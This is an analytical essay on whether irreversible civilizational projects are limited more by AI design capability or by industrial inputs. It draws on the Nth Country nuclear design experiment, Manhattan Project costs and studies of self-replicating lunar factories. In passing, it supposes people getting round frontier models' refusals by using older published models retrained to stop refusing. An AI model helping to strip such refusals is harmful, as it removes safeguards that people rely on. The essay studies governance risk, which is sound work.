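# Do irreversible civilizational projects need frontier AI, or mainly industrial resources?

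## The question and how to tell what holds a project back

An irreversible project is one whose main effects nobody could later undo, even if almost everyone wanted to. One example is sending self-reproducing probes to other stars. Each probe would build copies of itself from material it found on arrival, and the copies would travel on. *Space governance*, a survey by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes how such probes might settle most of the places that anyone will ever settle, and how hard it would be to reverse the decision once many had left at the same time. Capturing most of the Sun's energy and founding a regime that never ends would also be irreversible projects.

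Some philosophers want humanity to put these steps off until it knows better what it wants. The best-known plan is Toby Ord's, quoted at length in *What is existential security*, a commentary on part of his book. Humanity would first reach "existential security", where the risk of destroying its long-term potential is low and stays low. It would then enter a "long reflection" to work out which future is worth having, and only afterwards set about achieving it. Will MacAskill, a philosopher who has also promoted the idea, told Robert Wiblin in an interview recorded in February 2026 that trying to lock in today's best guesses could also lock in errors that nobody can yet see.

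Humanity would lose very little by waiting. The expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach every year, but *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) puts the annual loss at about one part in five billion of what humanity could otherwise reach. At that rate, ten thousand years of reflection would lose about two parts in a million.

A postponement lasts only as long as everybody keeps to it. Ord's arithmetic about catastrophes applies here. A steady risk of 1% per century brings disaster after a hundred centuries on average, but a risk that starts at 1% and shrinks by a tenth each century leaves a better than 90% chance of avoiding disaster forever. The chance that somebody breaks the reflection by starting an irreversible project would likewise have to keep falling, or be tiny from the start.

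Suppose developers have built the leading AI models to refuse to help with any such project. People still have earlier models on their disks, and some of those do not refuse. What could a person achieve with one of those?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and an older model is one that the frontier has since passed. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023 and is an older model now. An older model's abilities are fixed but not necessarily low. In 2060, a model from 2050 would count as old and might far exceed anything available in 2026. An unrestrained model is one that will help with an irreversible project, such as a published model that a user has trained to stop refusing requests.

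Models also get cheaper to run as they age. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, report that GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (fragments of words) in late 2022, and that less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate more cautiously that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. So the person with the older model can expect to run more and more copies of it.

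Whether frontier AI helps a project depends on what the project lacks. Design capability is the ability to work out what to build and how to build it, including the tests this requires. For a probe, that includes working out how it can slow down at its destination. An industrial base is the energy, materials, machines, launch capacity and labour that an actor can command, such as a space agency's rockets and the plants that fuel them. The bottleneck is the input that would bring the project forward most if the actor had more of it and the other inputs stayed the same.

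### Two production rules

Economists describe how inputs combine with a production rule, and two simple ones mark the extremes.

When a project needs inputs in fixed proportions, the scarcest input determines its output. If every probe takes one team-year of engineering and 100 tonnes of launch capacity, a programme with 50 team-years and 200 tonnes can launch two probes. An AI model that contributes another thousand team-years would not change that number, but another 200 tonnes of launch capacity would raise it to four.

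Inputs are substitutes when more of one makes up for less of another. Suppose the designers of a rocket engine need 100 units of knowledge about how it behaves. A firing of the real engine yields ten units and a good simulation yields one, so they could run ten firings, or five firings and fifty simulations. Each simulation replaces a tenth of a firing, so abundant thinking saves hardware, although few engineers would want to rely on simulations alone.

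Most projects lie between these two extremes. The economist Benjamin Jones uses a family of averages that covers the whole range. For two equally weighted inputs x and y, output is (½x^θ + ½y^θ)^(1/θ), and the number θ sets how much a shortage of one input reduces output. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, considers what happens when both inputs start at 1 and one then grows enormously. The table shows the result when one input rises to 100 and the other stays at 1.

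| Value of θ | Kind of average | Output when one input rises from 1 to 100 | Ceiling if that input rises without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | arithmetic (full substitution) | 50.5 | none |
| 0 | geometric | 10 | none |
| −1 | harmonic | 1.98 | 2 |
| −∞ | minimum (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 |

An earlier study by Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a value of about −1 in the median field, which is close to the unforgiving end. But the study looked at variation in the people working on a problem, so applying its figure to machines is an extrapolation. Jones offers some support for it by noting that a computer now does in a minute a matrix calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet progress in understanding economics has not sped up to match.

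### Marginal returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed treating intelligence as one more input of this kind and asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence". A marginal return is how much an extra unit of an input, such as a worker or a machine, adds while everything else stays the same. In his example, hiring more pilots does little for an air force that has run out of planes.

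Amodei lists five things that can hold back even a very intelligent AI. Processes in the outside world take time, so experiments are slow and often have to run one after another. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have too few accelerator results to choose between their ideas. Some systems are chaotic, so extra intelligence extends predictions only slightly. People impose constraints through laws, habits and institutions. Finally, physical laws set limits, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information.

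An unrestrained model loosens one of these five constraints. Amodei remarks that a well-behaved AI would not want to break laws or harm people, but someone with an unrestrained model and few scruples could ignore part of that constraint. The other four still apply, so people would still have to mine ore and wait for castings to cool.

Jones's model quantifies this idea, at least for research. Labour accounts for about two thirds of research spending in rich countries, and machines, materials and buildings account for the other third. If θ is −1 and everything in that third becomes infinitely productive while people keep doing their own tasks, research goes (1 − 1/3)^(−2) = 2.25 times as fast. If AI can replace only half of those non-labour inputs, because the rest are telescopes and centrifuges, research goes 1.44 times as fast. The speed-up can be much larger if AI also takes over human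 research tasks. With infinitely capable machines, it is at most fourfold if they take over a quarter of those tasks and 225-fold if they take over nine tenths.

These are upper limits per dollar spent on research, not construction, and they assume that wages and machine prices stay constant. They still suggest judging a newer model against an older one by whether it can take over tasks that the older one cannot do at all. Being better at tasks both can do helps little if those tasks are not holding the work up.

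People who accept all this still disagree about how much the other inputs limit a project. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, emphasizes limits outside the model. In their view, what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and people have gained it through tools and knowledge while their brains stayed much the same. AlphaZero taught itself board games in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but it took more than two decades because they had to practice on real roads, where mistakes can kill. Electric power did little for measured productivity until nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners had to redesign their plants to benefit from it. In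 *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor again argue that many limits on what AI can do lie outside the AI, so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design.

Much of this evidence concerns how quickly a whole society adopts a tool, including its regulators, customers and office routines. A single determined actor with its own factories could skip much of that process. The electrification example applies better to such an actor, because new factory layouts came out of years of experiment, and a lone actor would have to experiment too. Narayanan and Kapoor also decline to predict anything beyond the period they describe, and a reflection lasting centuries would extend well beyond that period.

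Others expect that AI far more capable than humans would find ways around most physical limits. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, but they estimate that AI research effort would still be growing at least 25-fold a year when it matched human effort. They concede that progress would be slower wherever it depends on slow or expensive experiments. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the dispute over how fast AI will advance, reports the criticism that forecasters underestimate how well very capable systems could get around apparent bottlenecks.

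Ordinary design improvements can get round a bottleneck. If a better design cut each probe in the earlier example from 100 tonnes to ten, the same 200 tonnes of launch capacity would carry twenty probes without a new rocket. At the extreme, a design for machines that build more machines could let a small industrial base grow into a large one. Amodei expects both views to be partly right. He expects other inputs to limit what intelligence can achieve at first, and intelligence to get round those limits gradually, though never round physical law. He was thinking of five to ten years. Someone trying to break a reflection that lasts for centuries has much longer, so the optimists about intelligence have a stronger case here than in the usual debate.

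People who expect superintelligence can still doubt that it could build whatever it liked. Genewein and colleagues take the prospect of AI far above human level seriously, but they name Dyson spheres, structures that would capture a star's output, among the things such an AI might prove unable to build. They note that rearranging matter takes time, energy and material, whoever plans it. They add that we can tell little from such general limits about whether a particular feat is possible. Judging that requires examining the engineering of each project.

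### Designer or labour

A project can use AI as a designer or as labour. As a designer, AI produces plans, software, calculations and test schedules. As labour, it runs mines, steers welding robots and finds out why pumps have stopped.

The capability threshold, above which a better model is convenient but not necessary, can differ a great deal between design and labour. A designer has to succeed only once, because anyone can copy a finished plan, and failed attempts do no harm if somebody can recognize the good one. Labour has to succeed all day, in large numbers, through machines with hands or something like them. Narayanan and Kapoor take an example from the sociologist Karen Levy's account of truck drivers, who also secure loads, inspect the vehicle twice a day, make repairs and deal with people at the depot. Those duties are much harder to automate than motorway driving. A model might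 therefore be able to design a refinery but not work in one, or run one competently without being able to design it.

The falling cost of older models matters more for labour than for design, because labour needs many copies at once. It also helps somewhat with design. Genewein and colleagues observe that running more copies does not make any single copy more intelligent, but a large organization of copies may achieve more than one copy could.

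### Four verdicts

For any project and any actor, a short series of questions leads to one of four verdicts.

- The older model is irrelevant because industry is what is missing. Hand the actor a flawless design free of charge. If the project still cannot go ahead, and the model cannot supply the missing labour either, then design was never the obstacle. A small group with perfect plans for a solar collector around the Sun, and no rockets, is in this position.
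- The older model is irrelevant because people can do the design without it. The actor has the industry and can hire engineers who know how, as when a spacefaring state builds a larger version of a launcher it already flies.
- The older model suffices. The industry is there, the available people cannot complete the design, and the model can.
- The older model is not good enough. The industry is there, and the design is beyond both the people and the model.

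Each verdict calls for a different way to safeguard a postponement. If an older model is not good enough, the frontier models' refusal keeps the project from starting, as long as no better model will help. If the older model is good enough, that refusal does not stop the project, and anyone who wants to protect the reflection has to watch the older models or the factories. If the older model is irrelevant, the safeguard depends mainly on control over rockets, refineries and skilled people, and little on control over AI.

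What holds a project back depends on who is attempting it and when. A government and a private group may get different answers about the same project, and those answers may change as industry grows and today's frontier models become old. The answer also depends on whether the project has opponents. Smelting metal on the Moon does not get harder when somebody else acquires a better model, so a model that is good enough for the task stays good enough. But when an actor has to outwit opponents who have newer AI, the AI capability it needs rises each time they upgrade. Genewein and colleagues single out adversarial situations, such as defending computer networks, as cases that may strictly require frontier models.

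## The atomic bomb: cheap design, costly material

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that made the first atomic bombs, kept separate accounts for the laboratory that designed them and the plants that produced their material. Historians can therefore price the design separately from the industry behind it, which is rarely possible for a large project. Twenty years later, another American laboratory tested how much work people with only public information would need to design a bomb. The bomb's history shows how far a good plan can get someone without the means to carry it out, although making a bomb is not itself irreversible, since a country can dismantle its weapons.

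### The Nth Country Experiment

After France became the fourth country with nuclear weapons in 1960, American analysts began to worry about the "Nth country", whichever came next. In May 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, which designed nuclear weapons in Livermore, California, asked two young physicists to act as that country's scientists. The National Security Archive (2025), a Washington group that publishes declassified American records, has assembled the fullest history of the experiment.

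David Dobson and David Pipkorn began work half-time, and Robert Selden joined them full-time in March 1965. All three had received their doctorates in 1964. Dobson had studied radioactive decay, Pipkorn iron under high pressure, and Selden liquid helium. None had worked on weapons, and Selden recalled that he had known nothing about explosives except that TNT was the name of one.

Under the rules in *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967), the physicists had to design a "credible" explosive with a militarily significant yield. They could use any unclassified publication and ask a committee of laboratory staff for calculations and experiments. They communicated with the committee only in writing, so that nobody's reaction could reveal a secret. They were to assume that any material was available in any shape, so the experiment excluded procurement and manufacture. *Postshot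 Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) adds that the laboratory also excluded the production of nuclear material, which the report calls the first major technical problem.

The laboratory had planned for the project to take one year. Late in 1965 the physicists thought they were a month or two from a final design, but they did not deliver their complete report until December 1966. By then they had spent about three person-years, not counting the time of the staff who answered their requests. Almost half of the three person-years went to writing and documentation. In April 1967 the laboratory tested the design on paper, and the committee gave the team a small cake inscribed "Welcome to the Club".

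Whether the design would have worked is harder to establish. Two Livermore physicists, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, reviewed it with computer programs the team had lacked, and their results disagreed with the team's. They wrote that confidence in the expected yield seemed unwarranted. The historian Wellerstein (2012) examined the heavily censored summary in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* and concluded that the public had no evidence of success. The best he could find was Dobson's recollection, decades later, that Frank had told him the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

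The documents that the National Security Archive published in 2025 improve the evidence somewhat. In the 1969 report, Frank told officials that the experiment had succeeded and that its success was not secret. A State Department notice from the same period described "a workable nuclear weapons design". Livermore therefore held at the time that the three had succeeded. But the censors still withhold the design, the test results and most of the reasoning, so outsiders cannot check that judgment or learn how large the explosion would have been.

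Another team might have needed more or less than three person-years. Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have managed it, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. But Eby and Germain noted that the team had picked a harder approach partly because it was more interesting, and that a real government might have preferred quick results.

Frank's summary also includes C. R. Henry's cost estimate for what the experiment had left out. Henry assumed a spartan plant that would make five to ten weapons a year with a staff of about 400. Each year, the plant would use more than 130 times as much labour as the design had taken. The plutonium would come from a separate reactor and processing works, which would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run. Henry called plutonium the "major expense" and expected its production to be the "pacing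 process", so the weapon plant would usually need only one shift a day. Plutonium was therefore the bottleneck, and hiring more designers or adding a second shift of assemblers would not have produced more bombs.

### What the Manhattan Project paid for

Wartime spending followed the same pattern. According to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, which draws on the official history, the project had spent $1.89 billion by the end of 1945. The US National Park Service puts the equivalent at over $30 billion in 2023 dollars.

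| Where the money went | Cost to the end of 1945 ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, mainly uranium plants | 1,188 | 62.9% |
| Hanford, plutonium production | 390 | 20.6% |
| Special operating materials | 103 | 5.5% |
| Los Alamos, the design laboratory | 74 | 3.9% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 3.7% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2.0% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1.4% |

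Oak Ridge and Hanford together cost more than 20 times as much as Los Alamos, and the workforce was split at least as unevenly. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project*, used a once-secret personnel history to show that employment peaked at 125,310 in mid-1944. Los Alamos and its associated sites accounted for a couple of thousand at most, or less than 2%. The project needed more people than that in total because workers kept leaving, including about a fifth of Hanford's construction workers each month. Wellerstein estimates that it hired some 485,000 people before the end of the war, or about one American in 250.

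The 3.9% covers designing the bomb but not all the thinking the project required. Somebody also had to design the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and much of that work is probably included in the construction figures. Nor does a small share of the cost prove that an input is plentiful, since a project can stall for lack of something inexpensive. What happened once the design existed is better evidence. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, notes that after the United States dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima, it would not have had enough uranium for another until January 1946. Material was the constraint in 1945, as Henry expected it to be for his imaginary country.

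### From paper to device

Wellerstein objects to headlines about students who "built" a bomb. The three physicists produced no nuclear material, shaped no parts and assembled nothing, and each of those jobs is difficult and can be fatal. He is right, but counting those jobs adds only to the cost of industry and labour, which already exceeded the cost of design.

The claim that bomb design is easy is weaker if testing counts as part of the design. Wellerstein thinks that the main thing designers lack is grounds for confidence, and that the United States and the Soviet Union got theirs from thousands of test explosions. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, which includes a chapter written with Graham Spinardi, describes how American designers stopped testing for three years from 1958 and came to trust their computer programs more, especially as senior colleagues left. A later test showed that the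 programs had badly underestimated how ageing affected the weapons. A team with a clever AI model and nowhere to test its designs could easily become overconfident in the same way.

Still, the lack of tests made the Livermore team's task harder in one way. The three physicists pointed out that a real team could change the design as it learned from building the device, while they had to get everything right on paper. Three person-years is therefore a fair estimate of the work needed for a design that experts took seriously. A design that a government would rely on would take an unknown amount of additional work.

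### Skill that nobody wrote down

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that much of the skill needed to make a bomb is tacit, meaning that people have it but cannot fully put it into words, like the skill of riding a bicycle. They learn it by practice or by working beside someone who already has it, so it can be lost when they die, even if every drawing survives. In interviews with the two sociologists, designers at American weapons laboratories insisted that calculation could not replace their judgment. Dennis reports that the laboratories needed about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good designer, and that the United States had only about fifty such designers at the height of the Cold War.

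The history of later programmes suggests that building a bomb remained hard even after others had done it. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb that would destroy Nagasaki. MacKenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb*, point out that Soviet designers set out to copy it and still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans took to develop the original. The British, who had sent scientists to Los Alamos, also took longer than the Americans. China needed about nine years and several hundred thousand people. According to American officials, Pakistan received a proven design from China and then spent several years learning to make it work.

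But these countries also had to produce the material. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that nobody can tell how long the design alone would have taken if the plutonium or uranium had already been available. The delays may have been due more to production than to design, particularly in the Soviet Union, which the war had devastated. The historian David Holloway, whose book the Carnegie Corporation (1995) summarized, believes that the stolen documents saved the Soviet programme months or even years.

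Livermore's early record is better evidence that tacit knowledge matters, because the laboratory could draw on the national stock of material. It opened in 1952 with access to everything Los Alamos had written down, yet its first two tests failed. Even these failures are not clear evidence, since Dennis adds that Livermore's designers were deliberately trying something different from what Los Alamos had done.

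Much of the missing skill was in running the factories. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) describes how Iranian engineers had plenty of information about building centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, but still lost a significant number before they traced the fault to the way technicians handled the parts. Iraq bought much advanced equipment in the 1980s, but a shortage of skilled people hampered both its uranium production and its design work. Carrigan found that successful states almost always relied on their own scientists, often after sending the first generation abroad to gain experience they couldn't get from written information. Five South African laboratory heads, for instance, had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States.

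The need for tacit knowledge therefore makes a project harder to repeat, in both manufacturing and design. Dennis thinks a lack of it slows a determined state but does not stop it. The amount required can also fall over time. PCR, a method of copying DNA, once depended on each laboratory having a technician with the right hands-on skill. Laboratories now buy a machine and train people to use it.

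A long pause would have the opposite effect. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that after perhaps two generations without design or production, states would have to reinvent the bomb to some extent, even with complete records. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, includes this erosion of skill in a framework for making disarmament hard to reverse. Postponing irreversible projects for centuries could likewise erode any skill that nobody practised. An old AI model stored on a disk could still explain the surviving documents. Trials of AI help in laboratories give some evidence on whether it could also coach beginners through the practical work.

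### First invention and repetition

Unlike the scientists at Los Alamos, the Livermore physicists also knew from the start that a bomb was possible. In their report, the three named this as an advantage, along with the large scientific literature published since 1945. Of the three objections, this one limits the lesson most, because the experiment measured the effort of repeating an invention, and the first invention can take far more. A couple of thousand people working at Los Alamos for a year would amount to more than 600 times the effort of the Livermore team. The Los Alamos staff also made and tested the bombs, so the comparison exaggerates the difference, but allowing for that would hardly close the gap.

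Governments are also more willing to fund a project once they know it can work. MacKenzie and Spinardi note that until 1945 the German and Soviet governments doubted that a bomb was feasible enough to justify an effort on the American scale. After Hiroshima, the Soviet Union made its modest research programme a top priority. Britain's test in 1952 helped persuade France that a country could build a bomb without being a superpower.

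The same knowledge can reduce the industry a project needs as well as the design work. The Manhattan Project pursued uranium and plutonium at once. Later programmes knew that either would work, so they could choose one. MacKenzie and Spinardi say this helped the early Soviet effort considerably. The three uranium plants at Oak Ridge cost about $1 billion, more than thirteen times as much as Los Alamos, where the bombs were designed. If the Americans had known in 1942 that the plutonium route would succeed, they could have skipped those plants, although they would have had fewer bombs in 1945.

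People attempting something for the first time are bad at guessing which part will be hard. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The physicists expected the material to be the hard part, and they were right about its cost, but they badly underestimated the engineering, which came to occupy much of the laboratory's staff.

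It is fairly clear that once somebody has completed a project and the science behind it is public, a few able people may be able to design it again, while the material stays as expensive as ever. An unrestrained older model would then replace only design expertise, the cheapest input. It would be irrelevant to a state with reactors, which can hire physicists, and to a small group without plutonium, which is stuck however good its plans are. The exception is a group that has somehow acquired the material but lacks the expertise. MacKenzie and Spinardi warn that if such material were ever for sale, much would depend on what buyers knew.

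Nobody has sent a self-reproducing probe to another star or captured most of the Sun's energy, so anyone planning such a project lacks the advantages the Livermore team had. They cannot be sure that the project is possible or which approach to fund, and they have no publications by people who succeeded. They therefore cannot use the Livermore team's three person-years to estimate how much design work their own project would need. The Manhattan Project is a closer comparison, and most of its budget also went to material, but it is a single case, and its physics turned out to be favourable.

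Most of these projects combine things people have done before with things nobody has done. Engineers have landed machines on the Moon many times, but nobody has run a factory there that makes most of its own parts. Unlike a better bomb design, which could not produce plutonium, a factory that built copies of itself would add to its owner's industrial capacity.

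## A self-reproducing factory on the Moon

A self-reproducing factory on the Moon would begin as a small set of machines, the seed, which would build the rest using lunar soil and sunlight. Once the seed had built a second factory, both could build more, so industry could grow much faster than the number of rocket launches. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build a copy of itself. The machine follows instructions to assemble the parts, then copies those instructions into the new machine.

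In the summer of 1980, NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education ran a ten-week study at the University of Santa Clara, where one team tried to turn this idea into an engineering design. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) presents the resulting design, and later proposals still start from it.

### The 1980 design

The team's seed weighs about 100 tonnes. After landing, paving robots melt the soil with focused sunlight and cast it into basalt slabs, which form the floor of a circular factory 120 metres across. Mining robots, modified from front loaders, dig up the surrounding soil and tip it into hoppers. A chemical plant separates the minerals and extracts useful elements with acid. The fabrication section casts parts and cuts them with lasers, and the assembly section fits them together. A roof of solar cells provides about 1.7 megawatts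 of power.

| Part of the seed | Estimated mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Chemical processing | 15.3–76.4 |
| Solar roof | 22 |
| Fabrication | 0.1–20.4 |
| Paving robots | 12 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Mobile assembly and repair robots | 4 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Other assembly, storage, transport and navigation equipment | 3.1–4.2 |
| Total | 63–146 |

Chemical processing may account for half the factory's mass, while the computer accounts for only two or three percent. The high estimate for fabrication is about 150 times the low one, which shows how little the team knew about that part. Freitas and Gilbreath call the numbers crude estimates and present the design as a proof of principle.

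The size of the seed and its speed of reproduction were largely assumptions. The team chose 100 tonnes partly because NASA could plausibly land that much, roughly the payload of four Apollo missions, and partly because a former head of the agency had used the figure in speeches. The team also assumed that a factory could make its own mass in one working year, then checked that its estimates of mass and power were consistent with that rate.

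On these assumptions, the seed would spend its first working year unpacking. The number of factories would then double every working year, reaching 1,024 after eleven. The team allows two calendar years for each working year in its growth table, presumably because solar-powered machines would stop during the two-week lunar night, so reaching a thousand factories would take about 22 calendar years. If all the existing factories worked together on each new one, N factories could finish the next in 1/N of a working year, and the total time would fall to about 15 calendar years.

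### What closure buys

This schedule works only if the factories never have to wait for parts. Closure is the share of a self-reproducing system's parts, usually measured by mass, that it can make from local material. The rest must be imported, and engineers call them "vitamins" because the system needs only a little of them but cannot do without them.

If closure is c, each tonne of new machinery contains c tonnes of local parts and 1 − c tonnes of imported ones, so one tonne of imports is enough for 1/(1 − c) tonnes of machinery. That is about 3.3 tonnes at 70% closure and 25 tonnes at 96%. Halving the imported share doubles the machinery each imported tonne can support, so the last few percentage points of closure add far more machinery than the first few.

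A thousand copies of a 100-tonne factory would weigh 100,000 tonnes, and at 96% closure, 4,000 tonnes of that would have to come from Earth. Landing a tonne near the Moon's poles takes about four tonnes in low Earth orbit, according to *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016). Most of the extra mass is propellant. The thousand copies would therefore need about 16,000 tonnes in low Earth orbit.

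The number of flights depends on how much the rocket can carry. SpaceX is testing a very large rocket called Starship. Its finance chief said in August 2026 that SpaceX aims for Starship to carry four times as much as its Falcon 9 (Wall, *SpaceX serious about building factories on the moon*, 2026). Falcon 9 can lift roughly 17 tonnes when SpaceX recovers the booster, so the aim is about 70 tonnes a flight. The table applies that figure to different levels of closure.

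| Closure | Machinery per tonne imported (tonnes) | Imports for 1,000 factories (tonnes) | Starship flights at 70 tonnes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 100,000 | 5,714 |
| 70% | 3.3 | 30,000 | 1,714 |
| 90% | 10 | 10,000 | 571 |
| 96% | 25 | 4,000 | 229 |
| 99% | 100 | 1,000 | 57 |

Landing the original seed would add six flights. The totals leave out spare parts and could be too low if each ship had to carry enough propellant to return to Earth.

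Factories that are not fully closed can multiply exponentially only while their imports also grow exponentially, because each doubling needs twice the imports of the one before. Going from 512 factories to 1,024 takes 2,048 tonnes of imports, about half of everything sent since the start. If launches stop growing, so does the rate of construction. Twenty-five flights a year would land about 440 tonnes, enough at 96% closure for 109 new factories a year, whether a thousand or ten thousand already existed.

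### The last few percent

The 1980 team cited earlier studies that had found that non-reproducing space factories could reach 90 to 96% closure. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, emphasize that the team itself aimed for 100% closure in materials, parts and energy, and that its design included a seven-tonne plant for making computer chips. But the team also thought that importing the last 5 to 10% might be cheaper.

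One reason was the amount of soil the factory would have to process. The team compared three lists of materials, including one with 84 elements based on American industry and one with 18 elements for the lunar factory. In every case, processing between 2 and 14 tonnes of soil per tonne of product gave more than 90% closure. Full closure took 45 tonnes of soil per tonne of product with the short list and 2,984 with the long one, because some elements are very rare on the Moon. A 100-tonne factory would therefore need 4,500 tonnes of soil with the short list and nearly 300,000 with the long one. Designing the factory to do without the rare elements replaces most of that mining, so better design reduces the industrial effort needed.

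Other parts are difficult because of the manufacturing processes they require. The team gave microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments as examples of likely imports, all of them light but hard to manufacture. Chips are the main example. Silicon makes up about 20% of lunar material by weight, but *Lunar Resources* (2014), a review of the Moon's resources, warns that semiconductor-grade purity may be hard to achieve there. Metzger and colleagues add that chipmaking equipment is heavy and would take up much of a new factory's capacity to reproduce.

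That equipment has parts of its own, which also have to be made. Ellery (2016) points out in *Are self replicating machines feasible* that a fully closed factory must make every component and every tool used to make the components. The 1980 team expressed this as a chain in which making each part requires, on average, r new kinds of part that the factory did not previously contain. If r is below 1, the full list of parts is 1/(1 − r) times as long as the original, which is twice as long when r is 0.5 and ten times as long when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the list never ends.

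Industry on Earth has solved this problem, because its machines and workers can together make all the machines it uses. But it is huge, and Freitas and Gilbreath say nobody knows how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be. A chipmaker on Earth buys its gases, pumps and lenses from other companies, which have suppliers of their own, while a chip plant on the Moon would have no such network around it.

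So the main thing missing is industry. Engineers already know how to make chips, and understanding the process better would not supply the pumps. Design can reduce how much industry the factory needs, even if it cannot replace all of it. Simpler electronics, for example, would need fewer suppliers, but nobody has yet shown that a lunar factory could make them.

### Growing an industry or simplifying the electronics

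Metzger and colleagues, who worked at NASA's Kennedy Space Center, propose building the missing industry on the Moon in stages. Their first set of machines weighs only about 7.7 tonnes and cannot copy itself. Instead, it uses poor alloys to make a cruder set, which has to be two and a half times as heavy to do the same work. Each later generation makes better materials and more complicated parts. Earth sends whatever the machines can't yet make, which is complete machines at first, then boxes of electronics, and eventually only chips. The fourth generation builds lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and the fifth uses them to make its own chips.

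In the model, establishing a self-reproducing factory on the Moon takes about 20 years and between 12 and 41 tonnes of landed mass. Landing 12 tonnes leads to an industry of 156 tonnes with 60 humanoid robots, while landing 41 tonnes leads to 40,000 tonnes with as many as 100,000 robots. Landing 41 tonnes would take only three Starship flights at the intended payload. But if the factories never become able to make chips, imports grow exponentially, and within a few decades chips alone become too expensive to launch.

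The result is less reassuring than it looks because Metzger and colleagues assume the hardest step. They set targets for the fraction of electronics made on the Moon, which rises from 90% in the third generation to 100% in the sixth. Their spreadsheet shows how valuable closure would be if engineers achieved it, without showing that they can. The estimate also leaves out the cost of developing the technology and of paying people to operate the robots from Earth.

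Manufacturing speed is another difficulty. The commercial 3D printers of the time made 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms of parts an hour, so each generation could take ten years to build the next. Cutting this to months would require machines at least four times as fast. Metzger and colleagues think that casting parts in printed moulds would be fast enough, which seems reasonable for brackets and gears but would not help make chips.

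In *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (2022), the engineer Alex Ellery proposes replacing all chips with vacuum tubes, the glass valves that controlled currents in early computers. They can be made from only a handful of materials, including tungsten, nickel and glass, under much less demanding conditions than chips. Tubes are bulky, so he would connect them as analogue neural networks, which compute with continuously varying signals, to get more computation from each one.

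Ellery's laboratory has 3D-printed a working electric motor, although it still involved wound coils and some assembly by hand. As of 2022, the laboratory had not yet printed the parts of a vacuum tube. The materials would also be easier to find on asteroids, which Ellery had in mind, than on the Moon. The 1980 team's figures put tungsten at about 0.36 parts per million in the Moon's dark plains, so a single gram would require three tonnes of soil at the team's assumed extraction efficiency. The factory could import its tungsten, but it would then again depend on Earth for a small but essential part.

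### What rockets can lift

SpaceX flew Falcon 9 about 165 times in 2025. At roughly 17 tonnes a flight, those launches put less than 3,000 tonnes in orbit, which was probably most of what the world launched. At that rate, launching the 16,000 tonnes in the example would take every Falcon 9 flight for nearly six years.

Starship is supposed to change this, but its record is short. In October 2026 the Chinese technology outlet IT Home reported that Starbase, the Starship launch site in Texas, had never launched more than five Starships in a year and had launched three so far in 2026 (IT之家's *SpaceX计划将得州星舰发射频次提升至每年456次，正接受美国政府审查* (2026)). SpaceX's plans depend on rapidly reusing the whole rocket, which it had not yet achieved. On the last flight before August, Starship released 20 Starlink communications satellites (Kovac's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the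 moon* (2026)). That shows it can deliver cargo, but 70 tonnes a flight is still a target.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American launches, currently allows SpaceX to launch 25 Starships a year from Starbase. The FAA's *Notice of Intent to Prepare a Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement* (2026) describes SpaceX's request to raise that limit to 100 and then, "within several years", to as many as 456. The agency has not decided. Public comments on what the environmental review should cover are due by 7 December 2026, according to Jspace News' *FAA extends Starbase comments on SpaceX Starship plan* (2026).

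The 229 flights in the example would take 46 years at five a year, nine years at 25 a year and about six months at 456 a year. But permission alone would not provide the rockets. SpaceX has so far used at most a fifth of the launches it is already allowed.

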